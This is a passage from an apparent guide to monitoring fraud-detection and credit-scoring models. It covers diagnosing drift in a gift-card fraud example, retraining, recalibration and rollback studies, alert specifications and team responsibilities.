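| Type of purchase | Payments, normal Sunday | Alerts, normal Sunday | Payments, this Sunday | Alerts, this Sunday (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online gift cards | 2,000 | 150 | 2,300 | 50 |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 850 | 97,700 | 850 |

The remaining missing alerts are all for gift cards. A team that searches hundreds of groups will find some drops by chance, but a drop of 100 from a normal level of 150 is about eight standard deviations.

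Group figures can also test a company's explanation of its own results. Upstart, a US online lending marketplace, turned 20.6% of applications into loans in the third quarter of 2025, down from 23.9% in the second. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Dave Girouard said the company's models had responded to economic signals by approving fewer applicants and raising interest rates. He first said the system was "behaving exactly as it was designed", but later said it was "maybe overreacting".

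Upstart's chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed the tightening to real volatility in the economy, the model's design and sampling variance. He expected changes in calibration to halve the unwanted monthly swings that calibration causes in the conversion rate. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the share price fell 14.8% and that a Jefferies analyst found the explanation confusing.

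A change in the mix of applicants may also have contributed. Applications rose by more than 30% in the same quarter, which Girouard attributed partly to marketing and cross-selling. If the additional applications had converted at about 10% and the rest at the old rate, the overall rate would have fallen to roughly 20.6% without any change in the model. Upstart says its models did tighten, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The headline figures do not show how much each cause contributed, but a breakdown by marketing channel would help separate them.

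### Separating changed inputs from changed risk

Alert counts, like any measure based only on inputs and scores, cannot show whether gift-card purchases have become riskier. To find out, investigators check a random 100 of the 2,250 gift-card payments that the corrected scores do not flag. They find nine frauds, compared with about one in 100 on a normal Sunday.

This suggests that the model missed about 200 gift-card frauds, with a 95% interval from roughly 95 to 370. On a normal Sunday it misses about 19. The team can split the increase of about 184 into two parts:

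- There were 400 more unflagged payments than usual. At the old fraud rate of 1%, they would add 4 frauds.
- The fraud rate rose from 1% to 9%. Across 2,250 payments, this adds 180 frauds.

Almost all of the increase therefore comes from higher risk among payments that the model does not flag. But the calculation treats all gift cards as one group. If fraudsters had moved to an unusual kind of gift card that was always risky, it would count the change as higher risk even though only the mix of purchases had changed.

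Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use individual cases instead of broad groups. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and give the most weight to cases it finds hard to place, since these are common in both periods. They then split the change in error into three parts:

change in error = (old error on shared cases − old error on all old cases) + (new error on shared cases − old error on shared cases) + (new error on all new cases − new error on shared cases)

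The middle part holds the mix of cases fixed, so it measures the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The other two parts measure the change in the inputs.

The right remedy depends on which part is largest. In one test, a model that predicted whether people had jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting the same data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers knew which remedy to try because they had created both problems, whereas a lender would have to work out which feature was missing.

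Averages can also hide a serious failure in one group of customers. If a model's overall accuracy falls by two percentage points and the whole loss is among a tenth of customers, accuracy for that tenth has fallen by 20 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT, which tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered an unacceptable loss, either from changed inputs or from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. It then tests which features could explain the loss. SHIFT keeps an explanation unless the data contradict it, so a small sample can leave many possible explanations.

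*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a performance change among several possible causes so that the parts add up to the total. The user has to supply a causal graph showing which variables affect which others, and a bank that gets the graph wrong may blame the wrong cause.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) combines several of these steps for credit models. Here the KS statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers, so a higher value means the model separates them better. The KS drift test instead compares old data with new.

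Wang's procedure has four steps:

1. Check that the fall in KS is larger than chance and exceeds the lender's limit. With a limit of 20%, an observed fall of 20.5% led only to closer monitoring in one simulation, because the confidence interval included smaller falls.
2. Adjust the old data to the current mix of products and channels. In another simulation, two products swapped shares, from 70:30 to 30:70, and KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. After the adjustment, the remaining fall was only 1.5%.
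3. Adjust the old data to the current inputs. When a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. The adjusted old data gave 20.7%, so the new inputs explained the fall.
4. Treat any large fall that remains as evidence that the model itself has deteriorated.

The order is sensible, but it has no step for data faults. After an error like Equifax's, a lender could wrongly conclude that its borrowers had changed or that it needed a new model. Wang tested the steps only on simulated data. In one simulation where the inputs had not changed, the classifier that separates old cases from new had an AUC of 0.644, although it should have been close to 0.5. Testing the classifier on its own training data could produce such a result, and a lender that did this might detect a shift that had not happened.

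### What changes in the model's explanations show

Explanation methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a score. If the bank keeps the model and the explanation method fixed, the explanations can change only when the inputs change. They therefore cannot reveal concept drift that does not change the inputs, but they can show which input changes affect the scores most.

In the example, a high number of recent payments on the same card is normally the main reason for a gift-card alert. This Sunday it contributes almost nothing, even with the corrected counts, because few of the cards were used more than once.

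Explanations can become less accurate as the data drift. Ozechi (2026) tested this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* by training an isolation forest, which looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels, on the first 60% of the IEEE-CIS transactions. The other 40% formed four later periods. In each, 54% to 70% of the features had shifted significantly, but two tests found no concept drift.

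To test the explanations, Ozechi replaced the values of the five highest-ranked features with typical ones. If those features drive the score, this should change it a lot. The average change was 3.49% in the first period and 3.17% in the last, a relative fall of 9.1%. The ranking of features stayed similar from one period to the next despite this fall, so a stable ranking does not guarantee that explanations are still accurate.

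Ozechi also found that the original model's explanations, when applied to updated models, had only 72% to 77% of the effect of new ones, although this gap did not widen over time. A bank that compares two model versions should therefore generate new explanations for each, using the same payments.

The evidence is limited to one data set, one type of model and one explanation method. The 9.1% fall may partly reflect the payments themselves, since replacing a value that is already typical has little effect. The tests could also have missed concept drift. One test checked whether fraud labels helped a classifier tell old payments from new, but only 3% to 4% of payments were fraudulent, so even a large change in fraud could have improved the classifier only slightly. The model's PR-AUC fell by 46% over the same periods, so a bank with labels would have noticed a problem without checking the explanations.

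### Signs of a coordinated actor

Timing and concentration can help distinguish an attack from ordinary drift. In the example, 210 of the unflagged gift-card payments were for €45 to €49. They came from three devices between 02:00 and 04:00, and each payment used a different card. A shop promotion could cause a sudden burst of purchases, and a company buying gifts for its staff might use one device, but neither would normally involve 210 cards on three devices.

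Similar payments from the same three devices began on Thursday, a day before the table stopped updating. The outage therefore did not prompt the attack, and repairing the table will not stop it. The alert had two separate causes. The team should keep the weekend's data out of training until it has corrected the counts and labelled the frauds.

Economic shocks usually look different, because they affect many customers and lenders at once. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports a Bank of England survey from August 2020 in which about 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Likely reasons include rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate their models.

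Forbearance also makes labels harder to interpret. A borrower who has lost their job may have no missed payments on record because the lender has agreed to postpone payments. The survey did not measure how much performance fell, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from changed inputs, changed risk or misleading labels.

A broad shock does not rule out an attack, since fraudsters can hide among customers whose behaviour is also changing. A skilled attacker can also make some changes that leave a detector's statistics unchanged, which limits what anyone can diagnose from statistics alone.

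### How a model's own decisions change the data

Sometimes the model itself causes a change. Suppose customers attempt 1,000 purchases of a certain kind each month, 300 of them fraudulent. The model blocks 350, including 290 of the frauds. The 650 approved purchases include only 10 frauds, or 1.5%. If the bank retrains only on approved payments, the new model will score these purchases as low-risk and approve nearly all of them. The fraud rate among approved purchases will then return to about 30%, and a monitor may report this as concept drift although the fraudsters have done nothing new.

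The same loop exists in lending. Upstart trains its models on repayments by its own borrowers, so tightening approvals for a quarter also leaves fewer risky borrowers in its later training data.

A lender can check whether a new cut-off explains a change in the default rate by comparing default rates before and after the change among only those borrowers whom both the old and new rules would approve. Suppose it raises its minimum credit score from 600 to 640, and the default rate falls from 5% to 3.5%. If borrowers with scores of at least 640 already had a default rate of 3.5% before the change, the new cut-off explains the whole improvement. The lender can make this comparison only if it has recorded every change to its cut-offs and rules, with the date.

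## Responding to an alert: retraining, recalibration, holding and rollback

Retraining is one of the slowest responses to an alert and often the wrong one to try first. In the gift-card example, the team found a stale table and a gang using many cards on three devices. Repairing the table restores 300 of the missing alerts, but the gang's payments still get low scores. Training, checking and approving a new model that recognises those payments could take weeks, and the gang would keep stealing in the meantime.

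### Fast and slow responses

The options differ in how quickly they work and how much evidence they need. The times below are rough, because approval procedures vary between banks.

| Response | Evidence needed | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: keep the live model and pause retraining | Suspicion that recent data are wrong | Minutes |
| Send more cases to manual review | Suspicion about one type of case | Hours, if staff are free |
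| Add a temporary rule | A few confirmed cases that share a pattern | Hours |
| Move the threshold | Recent error rates just above and below it | Hours to days |
| Restore an earlier version | Signs that the older version does better on current cases | Hours, if the bank has prepared for it |
| Recalibrate | Several hundred recent outcomes and a stable ranking | Days after the outcomes arrive |
| Retrain | Thousands of recent cases with trustworthy labels | Weeks |
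| Rebuild with new features or a new design | Evidence that retraining does not solve the problem | Months |

A temporary rule is the best response to the gang. Each of its 210 payments used a different card, so a rule that blocks gift-card purchases from any device that has already used ten cards that day would have stopped 180 of them. A company that buys gifts for its staff on one card would not trigger the rule. Lowering the score threshold for flagging payments would work much worse. If the gang's payments score about 1%, and 3,000 genuine payments a day score at least as high, the bank would have to flag all 3,000 to catch the 210.

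Rules go out of date quickly because the gang can buy more devices. Each rule needs an owner and an expiry date, or the bank may keep blocking honest customers long after the fraud has ended.

Manual review can start with little evidence, but investigators soon run out of time. *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection* (Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues, 2024) puts investigators' capacity at a few hundred payments a day. A team that can check 300 a day would need more than a week to review that Sunday's 2,250 unflagged gift-card payments.

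Recalibration fits a case like the 2016 LendingClub loans, where the model ranked borrowers as well as before but its probabilities were too low. Changing only the intercept takes far less data than retraining because the lender estimates just one number. If 1,000 borrowers with scores near 10% default at a rate of 15%, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 17%, far enough above 10% to act on. The lender then multiplies everyone's odds of default by 1.59, so that 10% becomes 15% and 4% becomes 6.2%. If the lender still rejects applicants above 10%, it will now also reject those whose old scores were between 6.5% and 10%.

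Retraining cannot supply information that is missing from the model's features. If no feature counts the cards used on each device, a retrained model may again miss a gang that uses many cards on one device, and the bank will have to add the feature and rebuild the model.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at US banks with more than $30 billion in assets, lists similar options for a model that no longer performs as expected. They include recalibration, redevelopment and an overlay, which is usually a manual adjustment to the model's output. The guidance does not count simple deterministic rules as models, which is one reason a bank can often add a rule faster than it can change a model. It also accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

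### What retraining costs

Computing is often a small part of the cost of retraining. Lebichot and colleagues retrained a neural network every day on the latest 61 days of card payments from Worldline, and processing about three months of data this way took 182 minutes in total. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) adds the costs of validation, governance and disruption to users. If four specialists each spend 20 working days on a new model at €750 a day, their time costs €60,000.

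The benefit of retraining can be modest. In the Worldline data, a model that was never updated found about 20.5 fraudulent cards among the 100 riskiest each day, and daily retraining raised this to 22.6. The experiment assumed that labels arrived after seven days and that each new model went live immediately. A bank that spends a month checking each new model would probably gain less.

Updating can also make a model forget. Fraud that appears only around certain holidays may drop out of the recent data, and a model updated daily gradually loses the ability to recognise it. Keeping old payments for training would help, but data protection law limits how long a bank can store them. Lebichot and colleagues preferred a group of ten neural networks in which they updated only the last layer. It found 25.4 fraudulent cards per 100 and forgot less than networks with ordinary daily updates.

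### Trying out a challenger

A challenger is a candidate model that the bank compares with the live one before deciding whether to switch. Once the challenger has passed tests on the protected cases that nobody can use for training, the bank can try it on live data.

In a shadow run, the challenger scores live payments without affecting any decision, so customers face no risk. But the results are lopsided because of selective labels, since only payments that go through can produce chargebacks. Say each model flags 1,000 payments a day and they agree on 800. The 200 that only the challenger flags go through, so chargebacks will eventually show how many were fraudulent. The live model blocks the 200 that only it flags, so the bank cannot tell which frauds the challenger would miss unless investigators check some of those payments or the bank releases a few at random.

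A staged release, or canary release, lets the challenger decide a small share of cases, such as 5%. This can reveal problems that a shadow run cannot, such as a surge in complaints from customers the challenger has blocked. As with random approvals, the bank should assign cases by card rather than by payment, so that the same model handles every payment on a card.

Small trials can easily mislead. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, give a standard formula for the number of labelled cases needed when both models score the same cases:

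n = (z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in accuracy that the trial should detect, and ψ is the share of cases that exactly one model gets right. The values z_α and z_β set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. For a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842.

Applied to frauds only, the formula gives a sample of about 370 labelled frauds to detect a five-point difference in recall when the two models disagree on 15% of the frauds. A bank with 400 frauds a day sees only 20 a day in a 5% release, so it needs almost three weeks of payments and then has to wait for the labels. If both models score all payments, one day provides enough frauds, although the bank still lacks labels for many of the blocked payments. A lender would have to wait a year or two for defaults, so it has to judge a staged release partly on early arrears.

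### Restoring an earlier version

Rollback is fast only if the bank has kept everything the old model needs, including the code for its features, its calibration and its thresholds. If developers have since changed a feature from euros to cents, the old model will receive amounts 100 times too large. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), few of the participating banks had explicit fallback procedures for failures of their fraud-detection AI.

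Rollback works best when a new release introduced the problem. For example, restoring the previous code would have stopped the wrong scores caused by Equifax's coding error. Rollback doesn't repair a broken data feed, and it brings back the old model's weaknesses. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automated rollback in credit or fraud could silently restore a model that the firm had replaced because of known flaws. If the old model missed a certain type of fraud, the bank may need a temporary rule for that fraud before it switches back.

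### Retraining with realistic delays at BGL BNP Paribas

Most research on retraining assumes that a new model goes live at once. The most useful test of retraining with delays is *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, a 2024 study by Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues with the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas. The bank typically waits ten days for labels, then spends 28 days on checks before deploying a new model. Deployment costs the bank far more than computing and labelling.

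The data covered 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years. Because the live system was too sensitive to share, the researchers built their own random forest, with the bank's guidance, to predict whether a transaction should be accepted or refused. They trained it on the first 400,000 transactions, then used the remaining three and a half years or so to compare 16 ways of deciding when to retrain it.

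They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The best method reached 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. This difference is large relative to the small gain from retraining. According to the abstract, ignoring delays overstated the benefit by up to 39.86%, which implies that a model without retraining scored about 0.578. On that basis, delays cut the gain from 0.013 to 0.0095. The researchers estimate that a 0.01 difference in MCC corresponds to about 3,000 transactions on average.

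With delays, HDDM-W, an error-based detector that gives recent errors more weight, did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. At €60,000 each, the detector's retrainings would cost about €1.9 million and the schedule's about €8.2 million. The schedule meant retraining about every ten days, so the bank would have had around three models under review at any time.

This is weaker evidence for detectors than it seems. After each alarm, an error-based detector had to wait 38 days for the new model before it could raise another, so it could trigger only about 34 retrainings in the whole period. HDDM-W triggered 32, so it was raising a new alarm almost as soon as it could, much like a fixed schedule of about 40 days. The researchers also tried many detector settings but only seven fixed schedules, and identified the best settings from the final results. A bank would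 have to choose its settings in advance.

The researchers also looked for methods on the efficient frontier, meaning that no other method achieved a higher MCC with the same number of retrainings or fewer. Fixed schedules were best for up to seven retrainings, and no method was clearly best between seven and 22. Statistical tests on the inputs never reached the frontier on the bank's data or on LendingClub loans, but another input monitor, which measured the divergence between old and new data, reached it on both.

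With delays, training on the latest 400,000 transactions, or about two years of data, gave an average MCC of 0.5857. Training on all past data lowered it slightly, to 0.5841, while training on only the latest 50,000 transactions lowered it much more, to 0.5723.

Other results suggest that frequent retraining was not the best use of effort. In tests without delays, tuning the model's settings once raised MCC by about 0.02, more than any retraining schedule added. Tuning them again at each retraining brought no further benefit. Retraining once over the whole test period achieved about half the gain of the best schedule.

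*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) also found that fixed schedules work well when retraining is limited. On LendingClub loans with artificial drift, and with at most 20 retrainings, a fixed schedule reached 70.4% accuracy after the drift. Retraining when errors crossed a threshold gave 66.7%, and using the ADWIN detector gave 69.2%. The threshold method used many of its retrainings before the drift began, in response to chance variation. Labels arrived immediately in these tests, which should have favoured the methods that respond to errors.

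Detectors did much worse in preliminary tests on the IEEE-CIS fraud data. In 51 of 54 settings, ADWIN used up its retraining budget on false alarms before the point where Dasari had placed the drift.

### Choosing between retraining, an alert and rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a system called RAR (Retrain-Alert-Rollback). It is a state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a few defined states and follows fixed rules for moving between them. It retrains only if three gates are open:

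- A detector has signalled drift.
- At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels.
- The live model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.

If RAR detects signs of trouble but a gate is closed, it alerts staff and keeps the live model. A new model first handles 20% of cases until 300 have labels, then all cases until another 600 have labels. RAR returns to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, if it is less accurate than always predicting the most common outcome, or if the incoming data look corrupt. After a rollback for corrupt data, RAR pauses retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a time limit expires.

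The researchers compared policies by their net utility:

U = correct predictions − C_r × N_r − C_a × N_a − C_b × N_b

N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and each C is the penalty for one of them, measured in prediction errors. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for a retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20% of it.

The tests of RAR used 13 data streams on subjects such as flight delays, weather and forest cover. None involved payments or credit, and five contained artificial drift or corruption. When a retraining carried the same penalty as one error, RAR did not beat all four main alternatives on any stream. Those alternatives were never retraining, retraining on a schedule, retraining at every drift signal, and retraining at every drift signal with a staged release.

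RAR clearly beat the first three rivals on four streams when retraining was expensive, but only within a range of costs. Depending on the stream, the range began at 41 to 237 errors per retraining and ended at 961 to 1,984. Retraining freely was better at lower costs, and never retraining was better at higher ones. When a retraining cost 1,000 errors, a simpler policy that weighed the expected benefit of each retraining against its cost beat RAR on seven of the 13 streams.

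Removing the staged release and its rollback improved results on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining took few resources. The release trials had rejected many models that would have helped. One likely reason is that 600 labelled cases, the size of each trial, are far too few to reliably detect a one-point difference in accuracy.

RAR's data filter caught 99.9% of blatant corruption, in which random values replaced the real ones, but only 0.5% of subtle corruption, which combined a change of units in some records with a few missing values. Sadeghian and colleagues designed the subtle version to evade the filter, but it resembles faults that banks have. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back a model for poor performance after the subtle corruption began. Even so, it made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions, out of 539,000, than retraining at every drift signal did.

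That comparison probably overstates how well simple retraining works, because the corruption lasted until the end of the stream. A model that had learned from the corrupt data was never tested on clean data again. A bank would normally repair the feed, and such a model would then start making new errors.

A further test supports ending a pause when the data are clean rather than after a fixed time. When real drift followed soon after a spell of corrupt data, a fixed pause was still blocking retraining in all 30 runs. RAR had resumed retraining in time in every run, and its accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed pause. The researchers built this data stream to create that situation after their planned test had failed to do so, so the result shows that the problem can happen, but not how often.

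### When missed fraud costs more than a wrong block

The utility formula treats every error as equally costly, but a bank usually loses more from a missed fraud than from a wrongly blocked payment. With M missed frauds at €76 each and W wrongly blocked payments at €5 each, it becomes

U = −76M − 5W − C_r × N_r − C_a × N_a − C_b × N_b

where all costs are now in euros. The €76 is the European average for card fraud in 2024, and the €5 is an assumed cost for lost business and calls to customer service. A bank with 100,000 payments a day, 400 of them fraudulent, might face this choice:

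| Option | Missed frauds | Genuine payments blocked | Total errors | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model after drift | 180 | 700 | 880 | €17,180 |
| Use a retrained model | 120 | 900 | 1,020 | €13,620 |
| Approve everything | 400 | 0 | 400 | €30,400 |

Ranking the options by number of errors reverses their order by cost. The retrained model makes the most errors but costs the least, saving €3,560 a day compared with keeping the old one. Retraining costs €60,000, which the savings recover after 17 days in use. With BGL's delays, the retrained model would go live only after 38 days, so its net benefit over 90 days would be about €125,000, compared with €260,000 if there were no delays.

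A temporary rule could help while the bank waits. If it stopped 40 more frauds and wrongly blocked 20 more payments a day, it would save €2,940 a day, or about €112,000 over the 38 days.

RAR's default settings would fail at this bank. They allow retraining only after accuracy falls by five percentage points, but this model's accuracy has fallen by only 0.08 points and would fall by only 0.3 even if it missed every fraud. RAR would also tend to reject the retrained model for being less accurate than approving everything. A bank would have to base these checks on costs, or on recall and false positives, instead of accuracy.

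Unequal costs also make it hard to apply the ranges in which RAR did well. A €60,000 retraining costs as much as 789 missed frauds or 12,000 wrongly blocked payments. The first figure is inside all four ranges, and the second is far above them. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that cost-based rules for retraining are less useful to organisations that cannot estimate what their models' errors cost. Lenders have this problem with wrongly rejected applicants.

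### How much a regulated firm can automate

Fully automatic retraining appears to be rare in European banks, though the evidence is limited. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. None of the banks let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. BGL BNP Paribas also prohibits feeding live data to its models without manual checks.

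The BGL and RAR studies give little reason to relax these rules. At BGL, more frequent retraining brought small gains, and the delay from human checks reduced them further. RAR's automatic filter missed almost all the subtle corruption, the kind of problem human checks are meant to catch. Neither study tested automatic retraining in a live bank, so neither shows how many bad models human reviewers would stop.

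A bank can automate the simpler steps. An alert can trigger training and a shadow run of a challenger model, so that the results are ready when staff begin their review. It can also pause scheduled retraining if the data look wrong. Staff should still decide whether to put the new model into use.

For planned updates, a fixed schedule is a sensible default, with alerts prompting extra reviews. The schedule has to leave enough time for the checks. In one of Dasari's tests, each retraining took slightly longer than the interval between scheduled starts, and only one could run at a time. The system skipped every other retraining and completed about 10 instead of 20. A bank that reviews one model at a time and takes 28 days for each would have the same problem if it tried to retrain every two weeks.

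Checks that were faster but equally thorough would help more than a more sensitive detector. When Simonetto and colleagues halved the deployment delay in their simulation, predictions improved for the same number of retrainings. Changing the delay also changed which methods worked best, so a bank that speeds up its approvals should retest its retraining policy.

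## Running monitoring as a reliability function

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. In the gift-card example, the table that counts recent card payments stopped updating at 23:00 on a Friday. A freshness check could have detected this within minutes, but the alert would not have helped if it went to an inbox that nobody opened until Monday. Software companies had the same problem with websites and servers, and they developed working practices known as site reliability engineering, much of which also applies to models.

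### Service-level objectives and error budgets

A service-level objective is a target for a measured indicator over a fixed period. For example, a bank might require that in any 30 days, at least 99.5% of payments get a score based on card history no more than 15 minutes old. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. At 100,000 payments a day, it is 0.5% of the 3 million payments made in 30 days, or 15,000 payments. If nobody had repaired the card-history table until 09:00 on Monday, the model would have scored about 242,000 payments with old data, which is 16 times the error budget.

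The budget also determines when to stop making changes. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes how developers at Google can release new versions while some budget remains, but must work on reliability once it runs out. A bank can do the same if faulty releases or broken feeds used up the budget. If the cause was drift or a new fraud scheme, a freeze would be counterproductive because the remedy may be a new model or rule. The freeze should therefore cover only optional changes.

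Targets for a model's errors are harder to manage than targets for data, because the outcomes arrive late. Suppose a bank's model normally catches 75% of 400 frauds a day, and the objective is at least 72% over 30 days. That allows 3,360 misses out of 12,000 frauds, 360 more than usual. If recall falls to 55%, the model misses 80 more frauds a day and uses up that margin in four and a half days. With label delays like those at Ant International, a third of the labels would still be missing after 30 days. By then the bank would have missed 2,400 more frauds than usual, worth about €182,000 at €76 each. The bank also needs faster indicators, even if they are less certain.

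### A specification for one card-fraud model

Suppose the model flags 1,000 of the 100,000 daily payments. The bank automatically declines the 750 with the highest scores, and about 36% of those are fraudulent. The other 250 go to six investigators, who can each check 50 cases a day. That leaves time for 50 more checks a day, which the investigators use to call cardholders about randomly chosen declined payments.

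The bank sorts alerts into three severity levels. Severity 1 means customers or the bank may be losing money, so the person on call has to respond within 15 minutes, day or night. Severity 2 requires a response within four hours, including at weekends, and severity 3 within two working days.

| Indicator | Alert when | Owner | Severity | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data freshness | The card-history table is more than 15 minutes old | Data engineer on call | 1 | Use a backup model that does not need card history |
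| Model response | More than 1% of payments get no score within 250 milliseconds | Platform engineer on call | 1 | Use the previous model, then simple rules |
| Decline rate | It is double the normal rate for an hour, or 25% from normal for a day | Fraud operations manager | 1 | Undo the latest rule or threshold change |
| Score distribution | The number of flagged payments is 20% from normal for that weekday | Lead model developer | 2 | Keep the live model and pause retraining |
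| Estimated missed fraud | Customers dispute more than 180 payments less than seven days old in a week | Fraud analytics manager | 2 | Add a temporary rule for the affected payments |
| Review backlog | More than 300 cases are waiting, or one has waited four hours | Review team manager | 2 | Ask customers for a one-time code in low-value cases |
| Estimated wrong declines | Fewer than 28% of the week's 350 randomly checked declines were fraudulent | Fraud analytics manager | 3 | Raise the decline threshold for the affected group |
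| Confirmed errors | Recall is below 72% for a week's payments, measured 90 days later | Lead model developer | 3 | Restore an earlier model if it does better on current cases |
| Monitor health | The monitor has not completed a run for 15 minutes | Platform engineer on call | 1 | Check the main figures by hand and pause retraining |

Early disputes are an early sign of missed fraud. If the model misses 100 frauds a day and customers report a fifth of them within a week, the bank normally receives about 140 early disputes a week. The alert level of 180 is more than three standard deviations above that if frauds occur independently. Frauds often come in clusters, so the bank should test all these thresholds on past data before using them.

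The score indicator counts flagged payments instead of using PSI. When flagged payments fell from 1% to 0.6% of the total, there were 400 fewer alerts a day, but a PSI with one bin for flagged payments and one for the rest would have been only 0.002.

The indicators have to suit the way the system makes decisions. Ant International intervenes on a fixed share of traffic, the riskiest 0.5%. The share of payments stopped therefore stays the same however much the scores change, so tracking it would not reveal a change. The firm could track the score at the cut-off instead.

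Each alert also needs a runbook, short written instructions for whoever responds. For a stale table, the engineer would confirm the time of the last update, switch to the backup model, repair the feed and fill in the missing counts. Finally, the engineer would mark the affected period so that nobody trains a model on it.

### When the model or the monitor fails

A payment system has to give some answer even when no model is working. At the error costs used earlier (€76 for a missed fraud and €5 for a wrongly blocked payment), the working model's errors cost about €11,100 a day. Approving everything would cost €30,400 a day, which is about €800 an hour more than with the model. Declining everything would cost about €20,000 an hour more than with the model. Approval is the better default for most payments, though its cost will rise quickly if fraudsters notice the outage.

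Large payments need a different default during an outage. If 0.4% of payments are fraudulent regardless of size, the expected fraud loss exceeds the expected cost of a wrong block for payments above about €1,250. The bank could ask for a one-time code for payments above that amount and approve smaller ones.

The monitor can fail too, and a broken monitor looks much like a healthy model because neither produces any alerts. A separate system should check that the monitor is running. To test whether the monitor would also detect a fault, the bank can feed it a copy of yesterday's data with an old timestamp or a missing column and see whether the right person receives the alert. The bank should also practise switching to the backup model, since an untested one may not work.

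### Setting the number of alerts from staff time

Google limits on-call engineers to about two incidents per 12-hour shift. Beyer and colleagues explain that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause and preventing a repeat.

A bank can work out its own limit in the same way. Suppose two engineers reserve 40 hours a week between them for alerts, and each alert takes four hours, so they can handle ten a week. If they keep half that time for real problems, they have time for five false alerts. The bank with 50 models and 100 features per model runs 35,000 tests a week, so each test can have a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 7,000. At a rate of 1%, the bank would get 350 false alerts a week, enough work for 35 full-time engineers.

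Such a strict threshold would miss many small shifts. The bank can avoid this by reporting shifts in single features weekly and interrupting staff only for the indicators in the specification.

Investigators' time sets a second limit. The number of cases averages 250 a day and varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, so a capacity of 300 is enough on almost all ordinary days. If two of the six investigators are ill, capacity falls to 200 and the backlog grows by 50 cases a day even without the random checks. The bank could respond by sending fewer cases to review, but it should not drop the random checks first. They are its only direct evidence about wrong declines, and the model may well be failing during a busy week.

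### Learning from an incident

After a serious incident, the people involved write down what happened and what would have stopped it sooner. Google's reviews avoid blaming individuals, because staff who fear punishment may hide the details others need.

A review of the gift-card weekend would show that the freshness alert is not enough. With it, the bank would have restored 300 of the 400 missing alerts by Friday night. The model would then have flagged 900 payments on Sunday, only 10% below normal, and the gang would have carried on without triggering the score indicator. The bank noticed the attack partly because the broken table made the fall in alerts larger.

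Monitoring early disputes would have detected the problem more slowly. The model missed about 180 more frauds than usual that Sunday. If customers had reported a fifth of them within a week, the weekly count of early disputes would have risen from 140 to about 176, just below the alert level. A second day like it would have raised the count to about 212, above the alert level.

The better remedy is to track flagged payments separately for high-risk purchases, because the fall in flagged gift-card payments from 150 to 50 is easy to detect. The bank could also add the gang's payments to its protected test cases. It could give each change a responsible person and a due date, since the review may not lead to any changes without them.

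### Who is responsible for what

The alerts in the specification go to people in different departments. A typical division looks like this:

| Group | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Choose features, train models and investigate changes in scores |
| Operations engineers | Keep the data feeds, model and monitor running, and switch to the fallback |
| Security team | Control who can change data and code, and investigate compromised accounts and insiders |
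| Fraud team | Review payments, write rules, label cases and identify new schemes |
| Independent validators | Challenge the model's design, approve the alert thresholds and test the monitoring |

Problems are easiest to miss when they span these responsibilities. A poisoning attack may involve accounts that the security team watches, labels that the fraud team assigns and a training set that the developers assemble. If nobody compares the three, the attack can go unnoticed even when each team does its job properly. One person should therefore be responsible for the whole model in production, with the authority to pause retraining or switch to the fallback.

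Incentives can also distort the monitoring. Developers who set their own models' thresholds have a reason to keep them loose. Investigators judged by the backlog may close doubtful cases as legitimate, and those verdicts become training labels. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk warns about conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. It recommends challenge by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. Internal audit checks whether this process works, generally without repeating the validators' tests.

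If a vendor supplies the model, the bank may not see its code or training data, but the guidance still recommends that the bank monitor the model's results itself. Equifax's coding error shows why, because lenders could have noticed it only through the scores. A contract can require the vendor to announce each new version in advance and report faults within a set time.

### What studies of practice have found

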